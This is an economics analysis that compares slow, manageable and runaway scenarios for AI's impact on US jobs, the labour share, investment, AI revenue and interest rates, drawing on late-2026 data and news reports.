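American executives expect AI to reduce employment at their firms by 1.2 percent over the next three years, while American workers expect it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. If all of the executives' cuts fell on cognitive occupations, those occupations would lose about 1.9 percent of their jobs by the end of 2028. If job losses keep pace with AI use, the substantial scenario implies a loss of about 2 percent by then. The executives' forecast therefore fits the manageable path, though they may be no better at predicting layoffs than at predicting productivity.

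### Unemployment and the labour share

The national job market was weak in November but showed little sign of AI. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that economists had expected a gain of 90,000 jobs. The government also lowered its estimates for September and October by 78,000 jobs. Yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0 percent.

The unemployment rate could fall because fewer people were looking for work. The labour force was about 1.04 million smaller than a year earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (2026). Economists point to retirements and tighter immigration as likely reasons for the decline, so it would be a mistake to count all of those people as unemployed. Doing so would raise the rate to 4.6 percent, the level the substantial scenario reaches in 2030. The number of people outside the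 labour force who want a job also fell, by 547,000 in a single month. If AI were driving discouraged workers out of the labour force, that number should be rising.

Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) explains that the economy may need almost no job growth to keep unemployment steady, because so few new people are looking for work. A monthly loss of 6,000 jobs is therefore less alarming than it would have been a few years ago, and it is tiny compared with September's 3.4 million resignations and 1.6 million layoffs.

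Building data centres is creating jobs that hide some of AI's possible effects on employment. Partly because of the AI boom, construction firms added 95,000 jobs and factories added 101,000 in the first ten months of 2026, after both had cut jobs in 2025. An office worker's lost job and an electrician's new one cancel out in the national total. This is a form of adjustment, but the electrician's job may last only as long as the building boom.

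The share of adults with a job, the measure behind the working lines, was 59.3 percent in November, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). An ageing population lowers it every year, so a decline isn't necessarily due to AI. Soto and colleagues separately track people aged 20 to 24 and those aged 25 to 54. Using the older group removes most of the effect of retirement.

The fall in labour's share of income looks more dramatic. The share reached 53.0 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, put it at 52.8 percent for the second quarter, probably using data the government has since revised. In Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Urges Preparation For Possible 'Serious Short-Term Disruptions' In Labor Market*, he says the decline began in 2001 and was especially steep over the past year, and that measurement problems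 explain only some of it.

AI's direct contribution to the fall in the labour share must still be small. If AI had fully automated the 1.4 percent of work in which it had a part in mid-2026, the labour share would have fallen by less than one percentage point. In all three scenarios, most of the fall comes later, so the record low is compatible with each of them. Another drop as steep as the last one would be harder to explain without AI, unless higher tariffs or a temporary jump in profits caused it.

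### Investment

Data-centre construction reached an annual pace of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the pace a year earlier. The equipment inside the buildings costs more than the buildings themselves. Investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter, and investment in software at 9.6 percent, according to early figures in Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). The five largest technology investors are together spending more than $800 billion this year.

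How much this spending adds to American GDP depends on where the equipment comes from. If a company buys a $10,000 server from Taiwan, investment rises by $10,000. Statisticians then subtract the same amount as an import, because nobody in the United States made the server. The purchase leaves GDP unchanged until the server produces something.

Before imports are subtracted, AI seems to be driving much of the economy's growth. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, attributes 50 percent of GDP growth in the year ending in the second quarter of 2026 to technology investment, or 44 percent on a narrower definition. After allowing for imports, Soto and colleagues estimate that AI-related spending contributed 0.73 percentage points of the first quarter's 2.1 percent growth. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that imports of computers and parts had taken away 0.45 points.

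Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculates that the two sides roughly cancelled out in the third quarter. That quarter may be unusual. The analysis firm Euler told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that companies had been stocking up on equipment before new tariffs took effect on December 4.

The same disagreement affects estimates for 2025. Gizmodo (2026) reports that Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs said AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth that year, while the International Monetary Fund estimated half a percentage point. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) gives a higher figure for recent growth, from the investment firm Apollo. Estimates that subtract imports are the right ones to compare with GDP.

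None of these numbers measures what AI does for the businesses that use it. A building boom could lead to any of the three paths, including a slow one on which half the data centres prove unnecessary. The manageable path depends on whether total capital grows, and the evidence for that is weaker than the spending suggests. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since early 2025, and that inflation-adjusted spending on other equipment has barely risen in two years. Data centres have drawn construction workers away from other projects.

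Computers and related equipment had been getting cheaper for decades, but their prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter, which suggests that supply is struggling to keep up with demand. The substantial scenario assumes that investors can add equipment fairly easily. If shortages persist, GDP will rise by less than the scenario implies, and wages could fall.

Wall Street expects the boom to slow somewhat. Its forecasts for 2027 GDP growth range from 1.9 to 2.5 percent, all below the 2.7 percent that the substantial scenario implies for 2026. JPMorgan's economists expect only a "benign moderation" in AI-related spending. They also worry about an economy that "flies on one engine", because a fall in AI share prices would reduce both investment and spending by wealthy households.

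### AI revenue and interest rates

Revenue is a better sign of AI's usefulness than investment, because customers can stop paying. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In late September, Axios put OpenAI's near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Both figures are unaudited and project recent sales over a full year.

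Together they come to about $135 billion. According to Mint, JPMorgan calculated in late 2025 that technology companies would need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue to justify the $5 trillion they planned to spend by 2030. The whole industry's revenue was then about $50 billion. Growth this fast is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is nearly useless to businesses. It is easier to reconcile with the slow path as a whole, since $135 billion is only about 0.4 percent of American GDP and many of the customers are abroad.

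The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds rose by about one percentage point over the past year, as one would expect if investors believed AI would have a large effect. The National Memo describes AI spending as the generally accepted explanation but suggests that investors may simply expect the Federal Reserve to keep its own rate higher for a while.

The rise in the ten-year yield would be strong evidence against the slow path if it were all due to AI and all real, meaning above inflation. In the modest scenario, AI raises real rates by only 0.1 percentage points by 2030. But the ten-year yield also includes compensation for expected inflation, and prices in October were 3.8 percent higher than a year earlier. Carollo and colleagues find that AI has raised inflation by making chips and software more expensive.

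Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, is more hopeful and thinks AI could speed up the discovery of ideas and keep growth well above its long-run average (Associated Press, *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, 2026). If investors agreed with him, yields on inflation-protected Treasury bonds should rise, because these bonds pay a return on top of inflation. Only the yields on ordinary bonds would need to rise if investors mainly feared expensive chips and energy.

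### Releases that could separate the paths

Most data from the next few months will come too early to tell the three paths apart. The government will publish jobs figures for December on January 8, 2027 and for January on February 5. The second report normally includes a yearly correction of past payroll estimates. A single bad month would fit all three paths, as November's did. Fourth-quarter productivity figures, also due in early February, will be as noisy as the last set.

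By the end of 2027, two measures should differ enough between the three paths to help tell them apart. The table compares their values at that point with those in mid-2026, assuming that job losses keep pace with AI use.

| By the end of 2027 | Slow | Manageable | Runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 1.6 times as high | 2.8 times as high | 5.3 times as high |
| Office jobs lost | 0.2 million | 0.9 million | 4.5 million |

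On the runaway path, the jobs reports would show office employment falling by an average of about 250,000 a month. That would be obvious well before the report due on December 3, 2027, especially if other employment held up. The difference between the slow and manageable paths is only about 40,000 jobs a month, which a change in the wider economy could easily hide.

Data on AI use can distinguish the slow and manageable paths sooner. The most useful data would come from repeating a survey of hours spent using AI, with the same question and the same kind of respondents. If those hours doubled between mid-2026 and mid-2027, that would be evidence for the manageable path, while growth of a third would be evidence for the slow one. The Census Bureau's figures come out more often, but they can't show whether a firm that already uses AI has started to depend on it.

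Steady employment in 2027 would be weaker evidence for the slow path than it might seem. David Mericle, Goldman Sachs' chief US economist, doesn't expect AI to start displacing workers faster until at least 2028, and in the Anthropic scenarios most of the job losses come after 2027. If AI use doubled while employment stayed steady, the manageable path would still be more likely than the slow one.
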